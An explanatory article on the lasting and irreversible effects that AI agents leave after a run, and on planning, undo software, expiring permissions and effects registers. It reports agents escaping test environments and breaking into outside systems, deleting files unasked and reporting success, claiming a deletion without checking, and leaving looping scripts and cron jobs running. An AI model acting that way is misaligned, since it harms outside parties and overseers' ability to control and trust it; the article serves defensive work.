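# Lasting and Irreversible Effects of AI Agent Actions After a Run Ends

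## What can remain after an AI agent's run ends

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, with little or no human input between them. It can send email, open accounts, write and run programs, publish web pages and spend money, and some of the effects last after its run ends. For example, a web page stays up, a subscription renews, and a person who read a message remembers it. Anyone who lets an agent act on real systems therefore has effects to deal with after it stops, including some that nobody can undo.

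### Agents, runs and shutdown

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program scans its output for requests in a fixed format, carries each one out (run this command, load this page, send this email) and feeds the result back to the model as new text. Each request is a tool call. A run is one continuous execution of an agent on a task, from its start to its time limit or shutdown, and a long run can contain thousands of tool calls.

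In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied a group of AI agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one) that ran day and night, with a mailbox, access to a chat server and free use of the command line. A timer prompted each agent to go through a checklist every 30 minutes, so an agent could start work without a person asking.

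Researchers usually keep agents inside a test environment, a set of machines that they control and can wipe afterwards. Many test environments have no internet connection, but others have one so that the agent can download tools or so that researchers can see how it handles the real internet. An agent has live access if it can act on real systems and people outside the test environment.

When an operator shuts down an agent by ending the surrounding program or switching off its machine, the model receives no more text and makes no more tool calls. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that change course in the middle of a task, splits an agent's state into two parts. The first is what the agent has read and concluded so far, which an operator can always roll back by cutting the stored text short. The second is whatever the agent has changed in the outside world, which an operator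 can roll back only in part, depending on the action. Shutdown affects only the first part. For example, when an agent opens an account, the company behind the service writes an entry in its own database, and that entry remains after shutdown because the database receives no signal that the agent is gone.

Agents can misjudge what remains after they act. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher asked an agent to delete an email about a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email program. It reported success without reliably checking that the secret was gone, and it lost access to its mailbox.

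This became a practical matter in 2026, when two developers and a government institute disclosed, within three months, test runs that had changed real systems. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case through a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped all runs of one test within an hour of an alert on July 28, but according to its *Incident Report*, it still had to work with the code-hosting company GitHub to remove what an agent had left there. In September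 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a break-in from January that the first search had missed. A month later the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some of them on US government websites, and judged their impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) counted an invented police tip among them. The delays are worrying for anyone who has to close a run, because Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

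### A small online shop

In those incidents, agents attacked real systems during security tests. Ordinary actions can also have lasting effects, as an invented example illustrates.

Suppose a research team gives an agent $500, a mailbox, a cloud account (rented computers and storage) and a payment card, and asks it to run a small online shop for five days. The agent signs up for services, writes to suppliers and customers, puts a product on sale, hires a designer and starts other agents, called subagents, to do some of the work. At the end of the fifth day, the program running the agent reaches its time limit and stops.

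A lasting effect is a change outside the agent's own process that remains after the run ends. This run leaves 25 of them: 2 scheduled jobs, 6 accounts, 3 subagents, 11 emails, 1 product page, 1 subscription and 1 commission to the designer. Nothing went wrong in this run. The table sorts the 25 effects into the six kinds that agents commonly leave.

| Kind of effect | Who holds it | Does it go on acting? | Who can end it | In the shop |
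|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | The machine or cloud service that keeps the timetable | Yes, at every set time | Whoever controls that machine or cloud account | 2 jobs |
| Accounts | The company that runs the service | No, but anyone with the password or key can act through them | The account holder or the company | 6 accounts |
| Agreements | The other party, along with any written terms | Through the other party, who may keep working and expect payment | Both parties together, or one of them if the terms allow it | 1 commission |
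| Published content and messages | The host or mail company, then every reader and every copy | Usually not | The host can remove its own copy; nobody can remove what people have read | 1 product page, 11 emails |
| Subagents | The machine or service on which they run | Yes, until they finish or someone stops them | Whoever controls that machine or service | 3 subagents |
| Payments | The bank or card company, and the seller | A single payment does not; a subscription renews | The payer can cancel a renewal; the seller or card company can return money | 1 subscription |

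How hard an effect is to end depends mostly on who controls it. If the two jobs and the three subagents are in the team's own cloud account, the team can end them without asking anyone. Other parties control nearly everything else in the table. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions from one session to the next, separates such things from the agent's own state because the agent does not own them. It argues that a payment, a sent message or a record in another company's system therefore often can't be literally undone.

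The survey also describes two ways in which an effect can continue after permission for it has lapsed. A scheduled action that somebody authorised last week may still run today, even though it is no longer allowed. A credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system) can keep working after the consent that justified it has ended. The team in the shop gave permission for five days, so both would happen on the morning of the sixth unless someone had built that limit into the timetable and the six passwords.

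Of the 435 works in the survey, only 27 include any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on an agent's stored state, and none reports how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. The search deliberately favoured work on rollback and permissions, so poor searching probably doesn't explain this scarcity, although the survey describes its figures as estimates, not a census.

### Lasting, active and irreversible

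An AI agent's effects can be lasting, active or irreversible, and these properties are easy to confuse. An effect is lasting if it is still there after the run ends. It is active if it also keeps acting by itself. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort. Active effects are often easier to undo than inactive ones.

Suppose one of the shop's scheduled jobs emails a discount code to customers every morning. The job is active, and an operator with access to the cloud account can delete it in a minute. The account then has no such job, as before the run. But deleting the job doesn't undo the emails it has already sent. Each email is a separate effect, and more go out every morning until someone finds the job and deletes it.

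The 11 emails from the run itself remain in other people's mailboxes and will do nothing more. But once a supplier has read what the shop is willing to pay, no one can make the supplier forget it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for controlling companies' agents while they work. The design guarantees rollback of an outside action only if a matching action can reverse it, and the paper acknowledges that a sent email has no such inverse.

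Some lasting effects have neither property. For example, the team can usually close an account that the agent opened and never used. Other effects have both. Software that strangers have downloaded may keep running on machines that nobody can list or reach.

Deletions can also outlast the run. If an agent deletes a customer's address and the team has a complete backup, someone can copy the address back. If there is no backup and nobody else has the address, it is permanently lost. The agent ran the same command in both cases, so nobody can tell from the action alone whether it is irreversible.

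Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn that observation into a test. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is to restore it can already write it back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deleted address with no backup can't be restored because no record of it remains. An email can't be taken back once an outsider has read it, even if there is a perfect backup of the mailbox. An account that only the service's staff can delete is a nuisance because removing it requires their help, but this is a much smaller problem than the other two.

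The two researchers use this to build a scale of five classes. R0 actions change nothing outside, and R1 actions meet all three requirements. R2 actions allow compensation, which is a further action, such as a refund, that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost. Recovering from an R3 action takes a human, an outside process or effort with no fixed limit, and R4 actions are irreversible. The classes depend on what the acting party can do with the authority it already has. Someone closing a run can usually do more than the agent could, such as write to a company with a request, so an R3 effect may still be resolved through letters and waiting.

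On this scale, the shop's emails are R4 as soon as they are sent, because the rules treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. The same rule applies to the product page, though perhaps only three people visited it. This strict rule is the sensible default because the team has no way to show that nobody read or copied the page.

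### Where the line is less clear

Other work defines reversibility differently. In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening agents' tool calls, starts from that definition. The definition is simple, but it covers only what the planner's description of the world includes, and that description rarely includes things like a supplier's memory. *Revisable by Design* calls an action irreversible when nothing can compensate for it or when compensating would be prohibitively costly.

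Whether a payment is irreversible depends on the definition. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary applications, lists a completed financial settlement as irreversible, along with a deleted account archive. Under the cost-based definition, a payment that the seller will refund is not irreversible. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the earlier state. A refund restores the balance on the card, but nothing can restore a state in which no payment ever took place. For the shop's subscription, the team cares mostly about the balance. If a payment tipped off a competitor, however, a refund would not undo that.

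Even a successful restoration can do damage, because it can erase work that other people did after the agent stopped. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small files that an agent had edited and a colleague had then edited again. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's later work in all eight cases. A more careful method, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent touched it, so comparing it with its earlier state would not have revealed the loss. The tests used only a handful of artificial files and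 tables, so they don't measure how often this happens.

The same experiments showed that recovery can depend on details a planner is unlikely to record, such as which browser was used. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

Irreversibility is also different from harm. A polite email to a supplier is irreversible but harmless, while an action that the team can later compensate for may badly hurt someone in the meantime. This is why Waghmare and Sufi do not treat their classes as judgements of severity. Active effects are more urgent because they can produce new effects every hour they run. Acting quickly after the run helps little with an irreversible effect, and most of what a team can do about it must be done before the agent starts.

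That is harder because people can't reliably tell in advance which actions belong in which class. The two researchers drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, and marked 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. When Sufi, one of the two, reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others were more severe. Because Sufi mostly approved the AI's proposals, the review is weak evidence about which set of labels is right. It is better evidence that the labels depend on assumptions about who might be watching and who could help with a repair, and that a first guess may well be too optimistic.

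## Planning a run so that its effects expire or can be undone

A team that has decided to allow live access at all can settle much of the cleanup before the agent starts. The planning goes in this order:

1. List every action that the agent's tools allow.
2. Sort the actions into those the team can undo, those it can only compensate for and those that are irreversible.
3. Decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which tools to remove.
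4. Give each expected effect an owner and an expiry date.
5. Open an effects register, which is a list of every outside change the run makes, and keep it where the agent can't reach it.

### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should cover everything the tools can do, which is usually far more than the task needs. A command line counts as one tool, but an agent can use it to send mail, schedule a job or upload a package. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which introduces the institute's free software for isolating agents under test, separates limits on tools from limits on the host machine and the network. A run with live access leaves the network partly open on purpose, so the limits on tools matter more.

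The same tool can belong in different classes depending on how the agent uses it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify each call by the broadest effect its tool can have, and move it to a milder class only if it matches a narrow form they have already examined. Checking that a call contains no dangerous words isn't enough, because a database request that begins with SELECT normally just reads data but can also call a function that changes it. Any call their rules don't recognise counts as irreversible.

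Toolmakers often label their tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of them. The protocol has no label for an action that someone can compensate for, so all 13 tools in that class were among the mismatches. The toolmakers' labels are a reasonable start, but the team should check every tool that can reach outsiders.

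For the online shop, the first three steps might produce this table:

| Action | Can the team undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Edit files in the team's storage | Yes, from a saved copy | Allow, after saving a copy |
| Set up a scheduled job | Yes, but not what the job has already sent | Allow, with an end date |
| Start a subagent | Yes, but not what the subagent has already done | Allow, with the same time limit |
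| Open an account | Usually, with the service's help | Ask each time |
| Buy or commission something | Partly, by refund or cancellation | Ask each time |
| Send an email | No | Ask each time |
| Publish a page | No | Ask each time |
| Delete the team's backups | No | Remove |

*Revisable by Design* summarizes a table like this with the reversibility ratio, the share of available tools whose actions change nothing or have an exact inverse. Here 4 of the 9 tools qualify, so the ratio is 0.44. Removing the last tool raises it to 0.5. The ratio is useful for comparing two sets of tools before a run, but it counts tools rather than uses, so it is the same for an agent that sends one email and an agent that sends a thousand.

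### A formal measure of irreversibility

People disagree about these labels, so a formula that replaced them would be attractive. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When an action puts parts of the world out of the agent's reach, the formula subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the size of that penalty depends on a measure called relative reachability.

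The measure compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. For every possible state, take how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline, and subtract how easily the agent can reach it now. Count any negative result as zero, then average over all the states. In symbols:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

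Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, S is the set of all possible states and |S| is the number of states in it. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if the agent can never get there. Otherwise, in a world without chance events, it is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that lowers R for more distant states. If γ is set to 1, R is 1 for any state the agent can reach.

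Suppose the only things that can change in a room are three vases, each either whole or broken, so the room has eight possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so with γ at 1 the measure is 4/8. If it breaks all three, the measure is 7/8. A simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so an agent trained on it has no reason to spare the second vase once it has broken the first.

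Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The agent took that route under the simpler measure, whichever baseline the researchers used, but under relative reachability it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

The choice of baseline also affected the agent's behavior. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When relative reachability used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, it left the dish on the belt. For a team closing a run, too, the better target is the world as it would have been without the agent, rather than the world as it was when the run began.

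Nobody can calculate relative reachability for the open internet. The exact version needs the reachability between every pair of states, and a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had not acted. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. If each of the shop's 25 effects is either present or absent, there are already 33,554,432 possible states and more than a thousand trillion pairs. That count leaves out everything a supplier might know or a customer might do, which no one can list. There is also no copy of the internet on which to simulate what would have happened without the agent. The sorting therefore still depends on people's judgement.

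### Allowing, approving or removing an action

Waghmare and Sufi set a default policy for each of their five classes. The agent may act alone if nothing outside changes, and may act and then notify someone if it can restore the earlier state exactly. For an action that it can compensate for, it asks first or stays within an approved budget. It asks every time before an action that would be hard to recover from, and it never takes an irreversible action on its own authority, though a person can authorise one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* similarly requires explicit authorisation in the policy for actions that nobody can compensate for.

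For the shop, this means approving 11 emails individually over five days, which is manageable. If an agent writes to hundreds of people, approving each email would be impractical, so the team could approve a fixed text and a list of recipients in advance, or remove the email tool. A spending cap on the card does not replace approval, because an agent can promise to pay for work without using the card.

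The check has to be in the software that carries out the tool calls, because agents don't reliably stop to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes a task whose instructions changed from archiving a copy of one file to permanently deleting every file in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted them all without asking and reported success. In another case, an agent's attempt to transfer $5 million failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often agents behave this way, but a single failure can delete a whole folder. Written instructions can also fail to cover ordinary actions, such as submitting a form.

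Approval takes up people's time. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their rules would require it by applying them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, without running the agent again. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without an approval request.

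The remaining runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. In 29 of them, the attack worked and the researchers could tell which action was responsible. Their gate would have asked before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that asks before every write would have done so in 18. The gate caught the other 11 because, once the agent has read some data, it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. This feature is worth copying, since it added only nine questions across all the ordinary runs. The replay can't show whether a busy person would have refused the harmful requests.

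### Compensating actions

The idea of planning a remedy for each step comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a way to run jobs that last hours or days without locking everyone else out of the database. A long job, called a saga, is split into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, and the programmer gives each step Ti a compensating action Ci. The database system guarantees that either all the steps finish, or it runs the first j steps and then their compensations in reverse order: T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

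A compensation reverses a step's intended effect without restoring the old data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight, and its compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the earlier number would be wrong, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime.

Suppose the agent running the shop opens an account with a web host (T1), publishes the product page there (T2), pays $40 for a subscription to a mailing service (T3) and emails a supplier to ask for stock at a certain price (T4). The supplier has nothing left to sell, so the next step, placing the order, fails. The team works backwards and finds that the email has no C4. C3 cancels the subscription and claims a refund, which returns the $40 but not the card company's $2 currency conversion fee. C2 takes down the page and C1 closes the account. The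 reverse order is useful here because closing the account first might leave the team unable to take down the page.

Garcia-Molina and Salem are more optimistic about undoing messages. They suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one that explains the problem, and for a cheque by telling the bank to stop payment. They concede that a fired missile may have no compensation. A second letter works well if the first contained a mistaken order, because the supplier can then ignore the order, but it doesn't help if the first revealed the shop's top price. Steps without a compensation should therefore come as late as possible. If the agent had first checked the supplier's website for stock, it would not have needed to send the email.

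Compensations can also fail. If the code for one has a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor back out of it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second version of the code or having a person repair the first. They also want the code for every compensation stored safely in advance. For an agent, this means the team writes down the compensation for each kind of action before launch, rather than relying on the agent to invent one later.

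*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, offers some evidence for this. When the researchers restored an agent's old prompt from a saved copy, its earlier behaviour returned. When they hid the old prompt from a model and asked it to write an undo, the behaviour did not fully return, with a gap of about 0.16 on their measure of how faithfully it was restored. They tried only three such undos, all similar. Neither method could reverse calls that the modified agent had already made.

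Subagents add a constraint on the order of reversal. When one process has started another, Garcia-Molina and Salem require the system to compensate first for everything the second process did, and only then for what the first had done before starting it. In the shop, the team should therefore reverse the three subagents' work first, and then the steps the main agent took before starting them.

### Software that holds back or reverses tool calls

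Several research groups have built these ideas into the software between an agent and its tools. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a system designed to let an agent act first and a person check the result afterwards. The system keeps a table that pairs each action with an undo action. If an action is not in the table, the system has the language model write the reverse call, then records whether it worked. The model can therefore be wrong once about each action, which is unacceptable if the action matters.

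Even undoing a simple action can go wrong. A Slack message can be undone by deleting it, but the delete command may also take the number of messages to delete, and a wrong number would remove other people's messages. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEx limits the damage by withholding credentials that the request doesn't call for. Patil and colleagues gave no success rate for the undo actions, so GoEx is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that undo works.

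Later designs prepare for the undo before acting. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It records which operations depend on which and stores the details a compensation will need, because language models tend to lose track of them in long exchanges. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts: one saves whatever the undo will need, one performs the action, and one reverses it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a full copy. But CoAgent discards the saved material once an agent's session is final, so a team that may want to undo something a week later has to keep its own copies.

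Email and payments need different treatment, and the most promising approach is to delay them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The paper's software lets the bookings go ahead immediately because it can cancel them, though there is a fee for cancelling the hotel. It holds the email until the bookings are settled and discards it if any booking fails.

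The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have been sent, for reasons such as a failed tool or a changed plan. With saga-style compensation alone, 400 of them went out. Software that restarts an agent from a saved checkpoint sent 200, and Atomix sent none. All three delivered all 500 valid emails. Two older methods also stopped all 500 bad emails, but only after the researchers wrote extra code for email. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled email in Atomix, 300 of the 500 bad emails went out, so the protection depends on how well the team labels actions at the start.

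Atomix also has a limit that no software of this kind can remove. If it is holding two emails and the second fails to send after the first has gone out, it can't recall the first.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds back all outward actions until it has checked the whole task, because steps that look harmless separately can be harmful together. In the paper's example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues based on the summary. Cordon intercepted the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows tested, while stand-ins for existing defences caught 14. Half of its rollbacks of local file changes took 4.17 milliseconds or less. Once Cordon has released a message, however, it can only provide a record and perhaps a compensating action.

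Neither system could hold the shop's emails for all five days, because the agent cannot continue without the suppliers' answers. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping actions by phase, so that the software settles a few related steps together. For the shop, one phase might be choosing a supplier and another publishing the page.

Other software refuses actions that it can't reverse. *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a tool call and scores the sequence by its weakest step. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80, and any effect on outsiders scores zero. The researchers tested it with six models in three simulated customer-service settings, and the average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from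 0 to 1, but the two strongest scored lower. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the retail setting. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the losses may be acceptable in some runs. However, a rule that blocks every email would end the shop experiment.

If instructions change in the middle of a run, the method in *Revisable by Design* goes back only as far as the first action that conflicts with the new ones. In tests that included 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting again and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. An agent can also help repair damage afterwards. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 judgements in which people compared two recovery plans. People's priorities varied with the situation, and they sometimes preferred a quick, targeted fix to a thorough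 long-term one. An agent recovered better when a model trained on these judgements chose between its plans. The researchers also built a set of 50 tasks to test how well agents repair damage.

An undo tool can give a false sense of safety. *Task-State Governance* deals with this by previewing any rollback and marking every effect that the software can't compensate for. The feature is simple, and any team that builds its own undo button should add it.

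### Permissions that lapse by themselves

After deciding what the agent may do, the team can set each permission to expire. The safest kind of permission is a lease, which lapses unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed this for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A computer may rely on its copy for a fixed term and has to contact the server to extend the term. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the term to run out and then lets others change the file. A crash can therefore cause a delay but not an error, and a short term keeps the delay short. The analysis in *Leases* favours terms of about ten seconds.

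An agent's credentials can work the same way, with longer terms. Suppose the team gives the shop's agent a one-hour key to the cloud account, and a supervising program renews the key while the run continues. When the run ends, the renewals stop and the key soon expires. The key also expires if the supervising program crashes or everyone forgets about the run.

A cleanup script is more fragile than a lease. Someone or something has to start it, its list of what to remove must be complete, its credentials must still work, and every deletion must succeed. If the machine that should run it has failed, the permissions stay in place. Teams should still write cleanup scripts, because a lease ends a permission but doesn't remove a web page. But they should not rely on the script alone to end an agent's access.

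If everything must end at 18:00, the last lease renewals have to be shorter, because a one-hour key renewed at 17:59 works until 18:59. The service that accepts the key must enforce the expiry, and its clock must be roughly right. The agent must not be able to renew the key itself, because a scheduled job it left behind could then keep renewing it indefinitely.

Many outside services offer nothing like a lease. A subscription, for example, continues unless somebody cancels it. The team can often add an end date anyway by choosing a payment card that stops working after the fifth day, asking the designer to agree to a closing date, or picking a one-month plan without automatic renewal. Someone still needs to watch these dates, because a declined card doesn't necessarily cancel what the shop owes.

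### Who should open the accounts

Accounts that the team opens and hands to the agent are much easier to deal with later than accounts the agent registers itself. The team knows how many there are, controls the recovery address and can often restrict what each one may do. It may not have to show the agent the real credentials either. In GoEx's design, the model sees a dummy key and the real ones stay in a separate store, so the model can't paste a real key into a web page or pass it to a subagent.

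If the agent registers an account itself, the password may be recorded only in the transcript, the stored log of the agent's messages and tool calls. The recovery address may be a mailbox that only the agent has used. If the agent lost access to that mailbox, as an agent did in Shapira and colleagues' study, the team could find it harder to recover any of the six accounts tied to it.

There are still good reasons to let agents register. The experiment may be about whether an agent can set up a business unaided, and the team can't foresee every service a five-day run will need. A sensible compromise is to have the agent ask before each registration and use an email address on a domain the team owns. The team can then read the confirmation messages and, after the run, reset the passwords. But for any service the team knows it will need, opening the account in advance takes a few minutes and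 avoids most of this trouble.

### The effects register

The register brings these decisions together. It has to be kept during the run because, as *Always-On Agents* explains, reversing an effect requires a handle on it, such as a job number or an order number, and the software has to record that handle when the agent acts. The program that carries out tool calls should therefore open a row before it sends each call and fill in the handle when the answer arrives. If the answer never arrives, the row still shows that the call may have had an effect.

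These are five of the 25 rows that the shop would need. The run ends at 18:00 on day 5.

| Effect and handle | Can the team undo it? | Owner | Expiry | How to end or offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily job that emails a discount code (job number in the cloud account) | The job, but not the emails it has sent | Engineer | Day 5, 18:00, set in the timetable | Delete the job |
| Account with the web host (username; password in the team's store) | With the host's help | Engineer | None; reminder on day 6 | Take down the product page, then close the account |
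| Mailing service, $40 a month (order number) | Partly | Budget holder | Renews on day 30 unless cancelled | Cancel by day 5 and claim a refund; the $2 fee is lost |
| Logo commission, $120 (email thread with the designer) | Partly | Project lead | Delivery due on day 9 | Accept and pay, or agree on a cancellation |
| Email telling a supplier the shop's top price (message number) | No | Project lead | None | Send a correction if the supplier might act on it |

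The owner should be a named person who will still be around after the run. An expiry date that no system enforces is only a reminder, so the register has to show whether each date is enforced. In this example, only the effect in the first row ends without anyone acting.

Rows should stay in the register after the cleanup, with a note of what someone did and whether they checked the result. Deleting rows too early can do harm, particularly if another agent helps with the repair. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents in the middle of tasks, edited either the record of events or the world itself, and let a second model continue. The wording of the record affected the second model's accuracy, which was 66% on the remaining targets with one kind of note and 51% with a neutral note. The second model could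 do worse with a record that looked clean while the error was still there than with an unedited record.

The register is also limited to actions that pass through the tools the team is watching. An agent with a command line can write a program that sends an email or starts a job by another route, and the register won't show it, so something may still be running even when the register looks complete.

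## Stopping scheduled jobs, background processes and delegated agents

When the shop's run ends at 18:00 on day 5, only the program that ran the main agent stops. The two scheduled jobs and three subagents keep running because other programs run them. Anything the agent started that was never entered in the register also keeps running.

### How work outlives the agent

The operating system records which process, or running program, started each other process. The one that started it is called its parent. On Linux and macOS, ending a parent does not automatically end its children. The system assigns each child a new parent, usually the first process started when the machine booted, and the child keeps running. Closing a terminal window usually does stop the programs launched from it, by sending them a hangup signal, so people often expect ending a parent to do the same. A process can survive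 the closing of the window if it ignores the signal or starts in its own session, which takes one extra word on the command line.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a supervisor for agents on supercomputers. At first, its stop signals reached the agent but not the physics simulation the agent had launched, because the simulation ran in a separate session. The developers fixed this by signalling the whole tree of processes.

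Scheduled jobs are harder to see because nothing runs between scheduled times. Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix machines, reads a table of commands and times and starts whatever is due. Each entry is only a line of text, so there is no process to kill, and the line remains after the agent shuts down or the machine restarts. System timers, a newer Linux equivalent, can also make up a run missed while the machine was off. Deleting an entry prevents future runs but doesn't stop a job already under way.

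The jobs described so far depend on the agent's own machine, but an agent can also set up jobs that run elsewhere. A code-hosting service such as GitHub can run a program at set times, or whenever a repository changes, if the repository contains a file with the right instructions. Cloud providers can store short programs, called functions, and run them on request. They also offer schedulers that make those requests. Even if the team deletes the schedule, a web request or a queued message can still trigger the function.

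An agent can also hand a task to another agent service, which gives the task its own session. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a system for running agents and subagents, a background program owns every session, so sessions continue when the user disconnects. Messages to an inactive agent wait in a queue until it becomes active. The system also records which agent started which, information a team needs to stop them all.

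| What the agent started | Does ending the agent's program stop it? | Does deleting the agent's machine stop it? | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary child process | Not reliably | Yes | Kill the process and its descendants |
| Detached process | No | Yes | Kill the process and its descendants |
| Cron entry or system timer | No | Yes, unless someone restores a copy of the disk | Delete the entry, then kill any job in progress |
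| Hosted code workflow | No | No | Disable the workflow and cancel runs in progress |
| Cloud schedule and function | No | No | Delete both and empty any queue |
| Session at another agent service | No | No | Cancel it at that service, along with any sessions it started |

### What agents have left running

The study by Shapira and colleagues gives the most detailed account of agents leaving such work behind. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents, and in one case study they tried four times to get two of them, Ash and Flux, into endless activity. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model.

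| Request | What happened | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | Ash checked at growing intervals | About 3 minutes | Ash stopped |
| Write the time into a file, then monitor that file | Ash started two shell scripts that loop forever | Not reported | Not reported |
| Compare notes with the other agent | Flux treated its own messages as another agent's | About 6 minutes | Flux ended the conversation |
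| Reply to each of the other agent's messages | Ash and Flux kept talking, and Flux set up a cron job to check for messages indefinitely | Accounts differ; not reported for the cron job | Accounts differ; not reported for the cron job |

Two versions of the study give different accounts of the last conversation. In the February 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues wrote that it lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and continued until the owner intervened. In their later web version, they wrote that it lasted about one hour on February 8 and ended when the agents stopped their own relay jobs, and they gave no token count. The later version is probably a correction, and 60,000 tokens would be very little for nine days. But anyone who cites the nine-day loop should mention the discrepancy.

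The two shell scripts are more relevant to someone closing a run. Ash left them running after reporting that the setup was complete. When the user asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash pointed out that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but it still didn't stop the existing two. An agent that can describe the problem won't necessarily clean it up.

Before these tests, the owner saw what looked like an endless exchange between two agents, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

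Shapira and colleagues also observed that their agents rarely set up cron jobs unless the owner told them to, so leftover jobs may be less common than this case study suggests. Many cron jobs failed to run until a software upgrade on February 10. This is a reason to delete jobs that appear broken, because a job that has never worked can start working after an update.

Longer records exist, but they contain less about individual jobs. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes 115 days with an agent system that one medical researcher used for writing, teaching, software and administration. The system included scheduled jobs throughout, but the study doesn't count them or give their timetables. It lists duplicate sends among the failures, without a number or a cause. Spending came to about $1,961, but Alzahrani couldn't retrieve some of the invoices needed to check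 that figure. Because Alzahrani was the system's designer, only user and sole analyst, and the study did not systematically count abandoned work, its record is likely to miss forgotten jobs.

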